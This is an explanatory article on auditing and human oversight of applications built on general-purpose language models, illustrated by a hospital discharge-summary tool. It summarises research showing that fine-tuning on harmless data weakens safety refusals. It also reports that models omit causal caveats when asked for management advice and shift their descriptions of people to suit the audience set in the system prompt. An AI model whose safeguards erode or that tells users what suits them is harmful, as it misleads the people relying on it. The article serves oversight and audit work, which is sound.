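# Auditing and human oversight of applications built on general-purpose language models

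## What are these applications, and what does it mean to audit and oversee them?

A general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, is a program that produces text and is not trained for any single task. Other companies rent access to such a model and adapt it to specific jobs, such as answering customers' questions, suggesting billing codes or summarising medical records. The resulting product, called an application, consists of the model and everything the company adds to it, including standing instructions, a link to a database, and filters. One model can be used in thousands of applications, and most of their users never deal with the company that trained the model.

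Auditing and human oversight are two ways of keeping such products from doing harm. An auditor gathers and assesses evidence about a product or company, then reports the result. An overseer watches the product in use and can step in. Accountants have long audited company books, and pilots and nuclear plant operators have supervised automatic machinery for decades.

These applications have spread quickly in US hospitals. In a survey of 2,203 hospitals, 77% used generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text or other content, in 2025, and 34% used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The share using generative AI inside their electronic record system nearly doubled in one year, from 31.5% in 2024 (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated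 With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*) to 61% in 2025.

### One request through a discharge-summary tool

A patient's other doctors use a discharge summary to learn what happened in hospital, what the diagnosis was and what should happen next. A clinician normally writes it by searching through the record, most of which is free text. Suppose a hospital licenses a tool that writes the first draft by calling a rented model. A doctor opens the record of a 74-year-old man who came in with pneumonia. The team had paused his blood thinner before a procedure and meant to restart it a week later. The doctor asks the tool for a draft.

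The request begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the tool's developer wrote in advance. One real tool, used at the University Medical Centre Groningen in the Netherlands, comes from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, and runs on GPT-4o. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes Epic's instructions in general terms, but their exact wording is a trade secret. They set the audience and the format, tell the model to leave out routine detail, and discourage conclusions that the notes do not support.

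The next step is retrieval, in which software fetches the patient's records and adds them to the request. Anything it leaves out can appear in the draft only as a guess. The Groningen tool passes on the problem list, coded events and certain types of note, in chronological order. Laboratory results and vital signs reach the model only if somebody mentioned them in a note. If the plan to restart the blood thinner is in a type of note that the software skips, using a better model will not fix the omission.

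Retrieval can involve a lot of hidden processing. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the team built at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, a group of five London hospitals, and tested in a secure research environment. The team left out some nursing notes that doctors had found less informative. When a record was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, they split it into five overlapping pieces and had GPT-4 remove the repetition before the main request. A mistake at that stage could pass into the summary with nothing in the text to show where it came from.

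The model then turns this one long input into a draft. Both hospitals used OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud service. A developer can change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The London team instead put four example summaries into the prompt.

A filter checks the model's input, its output, or both, and blocks text it classes as harmful. Default settings that suit the general public can be wrong for a hospital. In London, the default filter blocked requests because it classed language in them as violent, and the team had to install a custom configuration.

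Finally, the doctor reads the draft, corrects it and takes responsibility for it. Groningen's rules for routine use require clinicians to review and edit the draft. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 general medicine admissions towards a quality standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of the model's text, compared with 44.8% of the text that other physicians had written. A doctor at the end of a shift may well change less than physicians who were instructed to revise.

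The system prompt, the retrieval software and the filter are all what *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls components, meaning elements that shape a system's behaviour. Whether something is a component depends on whose system is being described. The filter is a single component to the hospital, but to the company that sells it, it is a whole application with its own components.

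### Who sees what, and who can change it

Four parties matter in most of what follows. The model provider trains the model and offers it to others. The developer builds the application (EU law, confusingly, calls this company the provider of the AI system). The deployer is the organisation that puts the application to work, and the user is the person working with it. For the discharge tool, the division looks roughly like this:

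| Role | Who it is | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the model | Training data, the model's internals, its own tests | The model itself |
| Developer | The records company | System prompt, retrieval software, filter settings | All of these, and the choice of model |
| Deployer | The hospital | Patient records, drafts, corrections, complaints | Where staff may use the tool, and how they must review it |
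| User | The doctor | One patient's record and draft | That draft |

In the Groningen study, Epic selected and maintained the model, and the hospital's researchers could neither replace it nor adapt the prompt. For good privacy reasons, the hospital withheld identifiable patient data from Epic and OpenAI, and nobody outside the hospital could read the inputs or the drafts. Epic therefore could not read the summaries its instructions produced, and the hospital, which could, had no control over the instructions. Neumann and Singh regard this as normal in AI supply chains, where each party sees and controls what it manages and typically nobody sees the whole.

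One organization can also fill more than one role. The London trust wrote its own prompt and configured its own filter, so it was both developer and prospective deployer, and could repair a fault as soon as its doctors found one. Most hospitals are not in that position. Richwine and colleagues found that 67% of US hospitals that use AI to generate discharge summaries get the tool solely from the company that supplies their record system.

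### What counts as an audit

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence about an entity's actions or properties, evaluating it, and communicating the result to those concerned. The entity may be a company, a model or a finished application. A ward doctor's impression that an application's drafts are usually fine is useful, but it is not an audit, because nobody collected the evidence systematically.

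A compliance audit compares the thing under study with a fixed standard. The London team designed its tool around guidelines from the Royal College of Physicians and an NHS England information standard, so an auditor could check a sample of its summaries against both. In a risk audit, the auditor has no such list and looks for anything that could go wrong, such as how the tool handles a three-month stay or two notes that contradict each other. Mökander and colleagues argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models. One reason was that standards hardly existed in 2023, which is less true now. Their other reason still holds. A model that people adapt to many uses does not fall under any one sector's rules, and a summary can meet every formal requirement and still leave out the patient's blood thinner.

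Who conducts the audit also matters. Internal auditors belong to the organisation they audit and report to its board. They have access to documents and staff, but they may be too close to their colleagues, and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business. External auditors are independent, but companies may refuse them access on grounds of privacy or trade secrecy. Mökander and colleagues conclude that language models need external audits, and that these work best when the company cooperates. They base this on incentives and earlier writing on audits, and do not compare successful language-model audits with failed ones.

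Audits also differ in when they take place. An audit before release can stop a harm before it reaches anyone, while one after release examines the product in real use, either as a snapshot on a given date or continuously. Most existing AI audits are snapshots, but Mökander and colleagues argue that some of the auditing of language models has to be continuous.

An evaluation can be both internal and external. The Groningen researchers compared 292 pairs of summaries, each with one written by the tool and one by a physician. All came from a single week in April 2025, before the tool entered routine use, so the evaluation was a snapshot before release. It was external to Epic, which had no part in the design or analysis, but internal to the hospital, whose own staff were judging a tool that the hospital went on to use.

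### What counts as human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. This is more exact than the phrase "a human in the loop", which can describe almost anything, including a person who clicks "accept" all day. Oversight succeeds if harm becomes less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the role, train them and give them time. They also need the power to intervene, since otherwise they are responsible for errors they can notice but not act on.

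Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, which runs in at least three layers. They apply this scheme to an AI tool that reads head scans, and it also fits the discharge tool fairly well.

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. The doctor notices that the draft does not mention restarting the blood thinner, and she adds it.
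- **Systemic oversight** looks across many cases for patterns. The hospital's safety team sees that surgical wards keep making the same correction, suspends the tool there and reports the fault to the records company.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal, professional and contractual duties. A compliance officer or a regulator learns of the pattern from incident reports, and can demand a correction or stop the tool's use.

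One person can hold more than one of these roles. The doctor is a user when she asks for the draft and an overseer when she checks it. The layers also depend on one another. If doctors fix their drafts without reporting it and no log records what they changed, the safety team will find no pattern. In the radiology example, the systemic overseers have the authority to mandate updates or retraining. A hospital in Groningen's position can switch the tool off or complain, but only its supplier can rewrite the prompt, so part of the systemic layer lies outside the hospital.

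The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. The researchers tested it by filling in a template for four domains, including hiring and air traffic control, and found that this exposed unclear responsibilities. They did not study whether hospitals that organise oversight this way harm fewer patients.

Oversight means correcting individual outputs, while auditing means looking for patterns across many of them. Of the 292 machine-written summaries at Groningen, 20 scored two points or fewer out of five for completeness. Half of those 20 lacked part of the clinical course, and nine lacked part of the management plan. At that rate, a doctor who signs ten summaries a week would see such a draft about twice in three weeks. She can correct each one, but she is poorly placed to work out how often they occur or notice which departments they affect. An auditor can do both, but only reports the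 problem, and somebody else has to act on the report.

The doctor has an advantage too, because she has the patient's full record, which the Groningen raters did not. They identified no invented facts, but they would have struggled to recognise a plausible invention or an omission that left no obvious gap in the summary. An audit could look for such errors by checking each summary against its source notes, but this would take much more of clinicians' time. Auditors can also examine the oversight itself, for instance by asking whether doctors open the notes before they sign.

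### How this differs from auditing a single-purpose system

Hospitals were using AI long before language models. A sepsis predictor, for example, uses measurements such as temperature and heart rate to estimate a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the 2025 survey, 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict similar risks for inpatients.

Auditing such a system is comparatively straightforward. The developer holds back the records of some past patients from training. The auditor runs the predictor on those records, looks up who developed sepsis, and counts the missed cases and false alarms. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) name three properties that make this possible. The evaluation has an obvious target because the system has one task, a definite scope because the inputs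 are of a known kind, and reproducible results because a second auditor with the same data and measures can check the figures. The auditor can also ask which patients the training data describe and whether they resemble the patients in this hospital.

A general-purpose model has none of this. Its provider trained it to predict text and tests it on benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning. According to Wang and colleagues, the link between those abilities and performance on a particular real task is often quite tenuous. The provider is also much further removed from any eventual harm. The maker of a sepsis predictor knows what the product is for and often develops it with the customer, whereas a model provider cannot foresee most of the ways its model will be used.

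The discharge tool also has a single job, so an auditor can ask whether its summaries are complete and correct, a question that makes no sense for GPT-4o itself. But while a sepsis prediction can be checked against whether the patient developed sepsis, there are many good summaries of the same hospital stay, so somebody has to read and judge each one. The input is whatever clinicians write, and there is no defined training population to compare with the hospital's patients. The Groningen team fixed the settings that govern randomness and generated each summary once, but an outside group could not repeat the exercise from the published account because the prompt is secret.

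Even the easier kind of audit was never universal. Everson and colleagues asked US hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 what they had checked on their own patients' data. About 66% had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% had evaluated most or all for bias, and 53% monitored most or all after deployment. Roughly a third did none of these for most of their models.

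## Why can a model pass its tests and still misbehave inside a product?

A model provider tests its model as it trained it, using instructions it wrote itself and usually complete, well-worded questions. In a product, the developer writes new instructions and may train the model further, other components alter the model's inputs and outputs, and the questions come from people who may be in a hurry or unsure which details matter. The provider's results can therefore be accurate for the model it tested but not apply to the product.

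### Instructions and wording

A system prompt often tells the model who its users are, such as children or nurses. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters where this information appears. They tested six commercial models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 50 descriptions of people, such as socialist, Christian and union leader. They put the user's identity either in the system prompt or in the user's own message, with a neutral system prompt. The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative each text was.

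For each group described, the team measured the gap between the most and least negative scores across audiences, then averaged these gaps over all the groups. A high average means that the model changes how it describes people to suit the audience. For five of the six models, the average was higher when the user's identity appeared in the system prompt than when the user stated it in a message. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.127 for GPT-4o and almost zero for GPT-4o mini, and each company's larger model showed the larger difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help to preserve inequality and the exploitation of workers when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally as pragmatic professionals when the user gave the same identity in a message.

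The models also ranked cases for scarce resources, including organ transplants, in 40 scenarios. Their rankings were compared with those they produced when no identity was given. Again in five of the six models, an identity changed the rankings more when it was in the system prompt than when it was in a message. When the prompts only hinted at the identity, the larger models' rankings changed more when the hint was in a message.

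The comparison is less controlled than the paper's title suggests. Only the system-prompt version told the model to answer in keeping with the user's identity, and that instruction may explain part of the effect. This hardly matters to an auditor, because a developer could easily write such an instruction without expecting it to change how the model describes other people.

Newer models are sensitive to framing too. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave six business findings to four recent models (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each finding, such as lower labour costs at firms that had adopted AI, showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. One prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, and the other asked for management advice to present at a meeting. Each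 model answered each prompt ten times for each finding, for a total of 480 responses. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a difference in size between firms that adopt AI and firms that do not.

Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic responses were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of the management ones. Of the 35 cautious management responses, 34 came from a single scenario, whose prompt asked how the company should judge the evidence. The other five scenarios asked for a recommendation or a way to explain one, and only one of their 200 responses was cautious. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, the cautious share rose to between 73% and 100%. The models could identify the problem, but they left it out when asked for a proposal.

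Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the contrast or make it less certain. The academic prompt explicitly mentioned causal relationships as well as setting a scholarly tone. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models tested, also graded all the responses. Okumura regraded 50 of them by hand and agreed with 45 of the grades, but all 50 were management responses from that model. Still, grading is unlikely to explain a gap of over 80 percentage points in every model. If the same thing happens in medicine, which the experiment did not cover, a model might flag a doubtful diagnosis in an exam question but state it without caveat in a discharge summary.

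A developer may not know every instruction that reaches the model, since the provider and other companies in the chain can add their own. Neumann and colleagues point out that a company that discovers biased output therefore cannot tell whether its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination caused it.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, and it can undo some of the earlier training even when those examples contain nothing harmful.

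*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions and answers can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned two models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, then gave them 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used training collection, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Mixing 1,000 safety examples into the training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share only to 22.1%. The researchers suggest that the model may lose earlier training as it learns new material, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

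Screening the training data is a weak defence. Filters can remove openly harmful examples but are likely to miss harmless-looking ones that weaken the safeguards, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes. Even data that doesn't resemble conversation can weaken them. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and a Mistral model became easier to misuse after fine-tuning on school maths, sentiment labels or code.

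Later work complicates this finding. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models until they did well at a specific task, as a real developer would, and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying unsafe text, graded the responses. The table shows the percentage it marked as harmful, before fine-tuning and for the version that did best at each task.

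| Model | Before | Maths problems | Science with reasoning | Single-letter answers | Yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The smallest model got worse on every task, while one of the Qwen models, which started with a poor score, mostly improved. The two alarming figures in the single-letter column are largely a grading error. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter tended to answer unsafe requests the same way, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless responses as harmful. The results also depended on the test questions. After fine-tuning on maths, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another.

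SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve the safeguards, had mixed results in the same study. It usually reduced harmful responses, but it lowered the smallest model's accuracy on the science task by eight or nine percentage points. On that task it also made the larger Qwen model less accurate and raised its share of harmful responses from 5.7% to 6.6% or 9.7%, depending on the version of SafeLoRA. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. Safety improved consistently in one model family, UltraMedical, and declined in three others, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe.

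A developer cannot assume that the original model's safety results still apply after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning does not always weaken safeguards. Most of these experiments measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which matters more for a chatbot open to the public than for a discharge tool that only doctors use. They do not measure whether a fine-tuned model omits or invents more information when it summarises a patient's record, so a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its old summaries would have to test that separately.

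### Components that work alone and fail together

An application can also fail when each component does what its maker intended. Neumann and Singh use the word "cascade" for the way components affect one another as each passes its results to the next. They list five kinds of transformation that a component can make, and all five could occur in a discharge tool:

- Augmentative transformations add information or abilities, as retrieval does when it fetches the patient's notes.
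- Behavioural transformations alter how the model processes its input, for example through a system prompt or fine-tuning.
- End-user contextual transformations bring in facts about the individual user, such as a doctor's saved preference for short summaries.
- Restrictive transformations remove or block material, which is what a filter does.
- Presentational transformations change the format or order, for instance by forcing the draft into fixed headings.

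Their main example is a mental-health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside service then classifies the case as a mental-health crisis, which brings in a crisis intervention plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to fit the plan. A remark about a stressful moment has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file. Testing the language model alone would show that it responds sensibly to a crisis, while testing the whole chatbot might catch the report but would not show which step led to it.

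Neumann and Singh (2025) call the chatbot example hypothetical in an earlier paper, *Caught in the Cascade*, and add that this kind of escalation may sometimes be appropriate. The example therefore isn't evidence of how common such failures are. Some real interactions are on record, though. At the London hospitals, a filter with its normal settings blocked requests containing ordinary clinical notes. The single-letter answers are a similar case. Meta designed Llama Guard to screen the inputs and outputs of products, so a developer who placed it behind one of those fine-tuned models could expect false alarms.

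Testing every combination of settings soon becomes impractical. If a tool has five components with three settings each, changing one component at a time from a default takes 11 tests, but covering all the combinations takes 243. Some components, like the chatbot's crisis plan, also run only for certain inputs, so a tester may never trigger them. This makes it hard to oversee a tool by checking its parts separately.

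Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat every output as the joint product of the model provider and the company that adapts the model. They want the provider to test on standard benchmarks and the adapting company to test in the setting where people will use the product. If the provider keeps the original model available, an investigator can also rerun a harmful request on it. If the original behaves acceptably, they argue, it is reasonable to trace the fault to the adaptation. This should work well for a badly written system prompt, but less well when the failure needs both a weakness in the model and an unlucky prompt. The original model would then pass, and the adapting company would take all the blame.

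### The people who use it

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford that gives the clearest measurement of the gap between how a model performs in tests and how it performs in use. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet) or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home.

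When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

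Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

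Two common substitutes for testing with real users predicted these results poorly. The models mostly passed a set of medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on those questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The team also had language models play the patients in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, but how well they did this in a particular scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. For the choice of action, the relation was weak.

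The participants acted out a written case, without the pain or fear of a real illness, and the models date from 2024. Newer models probably do better on medical exams, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether that would help real users or only widen the gap.

A doctor using a discharge tool knows medicine, and the retrieval software gives her the patient's details. But the software may miss a note, and she may delete a correct line from the draft or leave a wrong one in. The Groningen evaluation scored the tool's drafts, so its results don't show what doctors would have signed.

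### Cases that no test contained

Some failures depend on unusual inputs. Suppose one admission in 1,000 has a feature that confuses the discharge tool, such as another patient's note in the record. A sample of 292 summaries, the size of the Groningen evaluation, has about a 75% chance of containing no such case. A hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would see about 20 a year. The evaluators would need roughly 3,000 summaries for a 95% chance of including at least one, and they would still have to notice the mistake.

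A short test period makes rare or seasonal cases easier to miss. A test run during a single week in April, as at Groningen, is unlikely to include heatstroke. The Oxford scenarios covered common conditions, and the researchers warn that results might differ for rare ones. Evaluators can partly address this by writing unusual cases themselves, which is far easier than waiting for them to occur, but they can only write the cases they think of.

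### Matching the remedy to the failure

Random failures can appear in one run and not the next, even when the input is the same. A language model normally generates text partly at random, so one draft may mention the blood thinner and the next may omit it. If the omission happens one time in ten, a single test run has a 90% chance of missing it, and ten runs still have a 35% chance. The remedy is to repeat the test and report how much the results vary, and perhaps to reduce the randomness in the model's settings. Bean and colleagues sampled 60 responses per model for each scenario. The Groningen evaluation used a single draft of each summary, so it cannot show how much the drafts vary.

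Recent models can be very consistent when the same prompt is repeated. In the management half of Okumura's experiment, which used 2026 models, all ten repeats agreed on whether the response was cautious in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and scenario. This does not prove that newer models are more consistent than older ones, because the experiment included no older ones. The 2024 models in the Oxford study were already fairly consistent, with simulated patients choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations. However, the 2026 models gave opposite kinds of answer when the wording of the prompt changed, so repeating only one of the prompts would have made them look reliable.

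When similar messages get different answers, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was the wording or chance. Two participants in the Oxford trial sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Nobody can tell the cause from two conversations, but running each message many times would help.

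Systematic failures recur under the same conditions, so repeating a test that lacks those conditions will not expose them. Most of the failures measured above are systematic, including the missing caution in management advice and the information that patients left out. The remedy is to test the product as people will use it, with its actual system prompt, any fine-tuned model, its filters and users like the intended ones, and to vary these deliberately. This requires no scientific advances, though it costs more than running a benchmark, especially when it involves recruiting people.

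Nobody could reasonably foresee some failures, such as one that occurs because ward staff start using a new abbreviation after testing ends. No test plan can cover these, so a hospital has to rely on its overseers to notice them and limit the harm.

Problems that were once unforeseeable can become foreseeable as people learn more. Before Qi and colleagues published their results in 2023, few developers would have thought to recheck a model's refusals after training it on harmless examples. A developer who skips that check today is omitting a known test.

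## Should auditors examine the company, the model or the application?

A discharge tool can fail because of how the provider trained the model, because of something the developer added, or because of the way doctors use it. An auditor who examines only one of these will miss faults in the others. In 2023 Mökander and colleagues proposed separate audits of the company that trains the model, the model itself and the applications that use it. Other writers argue that auditors should concentrate on either the company or the applications, or that all three audits miss something that falls between them.

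### Three audits that feed one another

A governance audit examines the company that provides the model. Auditors check whether its procedures would catch the particular risks of language models, assemble a dated record of how the company designed, trained and tested the model, and identify who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the model itself after initial training but before anyone adapts it to a product. An application audit examines a finished product before release and while it is in use.

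| Audit | What auditors examine | What they need to see | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility | Documents, staff, premises and training data | A full report for the provider's directors, with extracts for regulators and developers |
| Model | Performance, response to unexpected input, leakage of training data, truthfulness | The model and its training data | An account of what the model can and cannot do |
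| Application | The product's purpose and its effects on people | Often only inputs, outputs and published documents | Findings, made public at least in summary, and logs of effects in use |

Because model auditors cannot know what people will use the model for, Mökander and colleagues suggest testing it on many possible uses and combining the results. They also suggest focusing on characteristics that relate to known social risks, carry over into products and can be measured. One of their examples is truthfulness, which auditors could measure with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 38 fields including healthcare. They concede that a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialised field.

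An application audit has two parts, a functionality audit and an impact audit. In the functionality audit, auditors ask whether the application's purpose is lawful and ethical, and then whether the application fits the model provider's intended uses and allows for the model's known weaknesses. If the purpose is unlawful, the model's performance does not matter. In the impact audit, auditors study how the outputs affect different groups of people and the environment, regardless of the application's purpose or design. They can start before release by trying the application in a sandbox (a test environment that imitates the real one), and continue afterwards by checking outputs against set limits. Impact is much harder to establish than purpose. For example, a poor summary may cause harm weeks later, when a family doctor relies on it, and by then the harm may have several other possible causes.

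Each audit produces information that the others use. In a governance audit, the provider must state the model's intended and forbidden uses, and functionality auditors check the application against that statement. Model auditors list the model's weaknesses, and functionality auditors check whether the application's developer designed around them. Logs from application audits show how the model behaves in real use, so the provider can use them to retrain the model or correct its documentation. Governance auditors check that the provider has a procedure for doing this. Without such a procedure, problems found at a hospital, for example, might never reach anyone who could change the model.

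Seven claims about auditing language models lie behind the design. Four restate the conditions for a sound audit: it looks beyond compliance with fixed rules, outsiders conduct it, the provider cooperates, and some of the work continues after release. The other three shape the division into governance, model and application audits:

- Auditors must examine both the organisation and the technology.
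- Methods for auditing technology need substantial changes, because they grew up around systems with one known function.
- Model audits will play a key role, because providers know little about how others will use their models.

Governance and application audits already had a long history in software engineering, so the scheme's main addition is an independent audit of the model itself. The team based the scheme on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers. The team did not test it on a real provider, model and product, so the number of faults the three audits would catch together is unknown.

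### A missing blood thinner at each level

Governance auditors at the model provider would never see the discharge summary that fails to mention restarting the man's blood thinner. They could find out whether the provider permits clinical use, whether it tests for omissions in long documents, and whether a complaint from a records company would reach an engineer.

Model auditors could give the model several hundred long patient records, each containing one instruction about medication, and count how many summaries leave it out. If omissions became more common as records grew longer, every developer of such tools would want to know. But the auditors would have to think of this test. A standard test of truthfulness would not be enough, because a summary that omits the blood thinner may contain no false statements.

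Functionality auditors would ask what the developer had done about that result. The tool might, for example, warn doctors about long records or list medication changes in a separate step. Impact auditors would compare signed summaries with the patients' full notes and, ideally, find out whether patients had restarted their medicines. They would also check whether omissions were more common in particular groups, such as patients with very long stays.

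Now suppose the model works correctly but the retrieval software skips the type of note that contains the plan. The provider's procedures are sound, and the model passes its audit because the auditors' test records included the instruction. The functionality auditors find a lawful purpose and sensible precautions. Only the impact audit reveals the problem, and only if the auditors read the full notes instead of the selection that reached the model. Even then, they learn that summaries omit medication plans but not why.

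### The case for auditing uses

Some writers would put most of the effort into auditing the application. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for looking beyond the model in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter. They point out that a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link, can look just like an ordinary work email. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Testing the model alone therefore cannot establish whether an output is safe, because that depends on circumstances outside the model.

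This argument is convincing for misuse, the essay's main subject, but less so for a discharge tool, whose doctors aren't trying to deceive anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that studying models makes sense where people rely too heavily on flawed medical or legal advice. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the two titles suggest.

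MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* offers a more practical reason to start with uses. It argues that language models are hard to audit because they have so many uses, so organisations should audit one use at a time, beginning where the stakes are highest. For each use, the organisation asks who could get hurt and how, consults the people affected, and then monitors for those harms, all without needing to understand the model's inner workings. A hospital could do this now, and patients or family doctors might well name missing medication as a danger before any engineer did.

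Auditing only applications duplicates work. If a hundred hospitals use tools that share a model that tends to drop instructions from long records, each hospital would have to discover the fault separately, and none could repair it. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, call the choice between auditing models and auditing applications a "false dichotomy". Auditors can check at several stages, and some problems, such as how a provider sourced its training data, are easier to deal with before any application exists.

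Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, accepts that all three levels matter but doubts that anyone can audit them all. Companies that rent a model cannot demand to inspect the provider's processes, and few rules require providers to undergo deep audits. He therefore applies the "zero trust" principle from cybersecurity, which is to trust no component until someone has checked it. In his method, auditors first probe the model from outside with automated conversations, some of them hostile, and rate the severity of what they find. They rate a dangerous answer as more severe if it appears in ordinary conversation than if it takes deliberate manipulation to produce. They then use knowledge of the application, its users and its rules to estimate the actual risk.

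Under this method, a model that drops medication instructions during normal use would have a severe fault. The risk would be lower in a hospital where pharmacists check every prescription against the notes than in one where nobody does. The method is still only a proposal, but it shows that auditors can shift their effort towards applications and still test models. They would mainly give up inspecting the provider's organisation, because they lack access to it. If the law gave them that access, much of the objection to inspecting it would disappear.

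### The case for auditing providers

The opposite view is that auditors should start with the companies that train the leading models, because there are few of them and a great many companies build on their models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. They consider it sensible for regulators to begin with the model providers, which usually have the money and expertise to reduce risks. Their article is about regulation, but the same reasoning applies to audits, since nobody could send a team of experts to 18,000 organisations.

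Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of the most advanced AI companies should examine the whole organisation, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model can pass every test even though the company has left it open to theft, and a model can do harm inside the company without being released to the public.

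The same warning applies to auditors who examine only the provider, because even a thorough audit there will not show which notes a hospital's retrieval software leaves out. Even within the provider, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes governance audits as insufficient on their own, because they can become disconnected from what the technology does.

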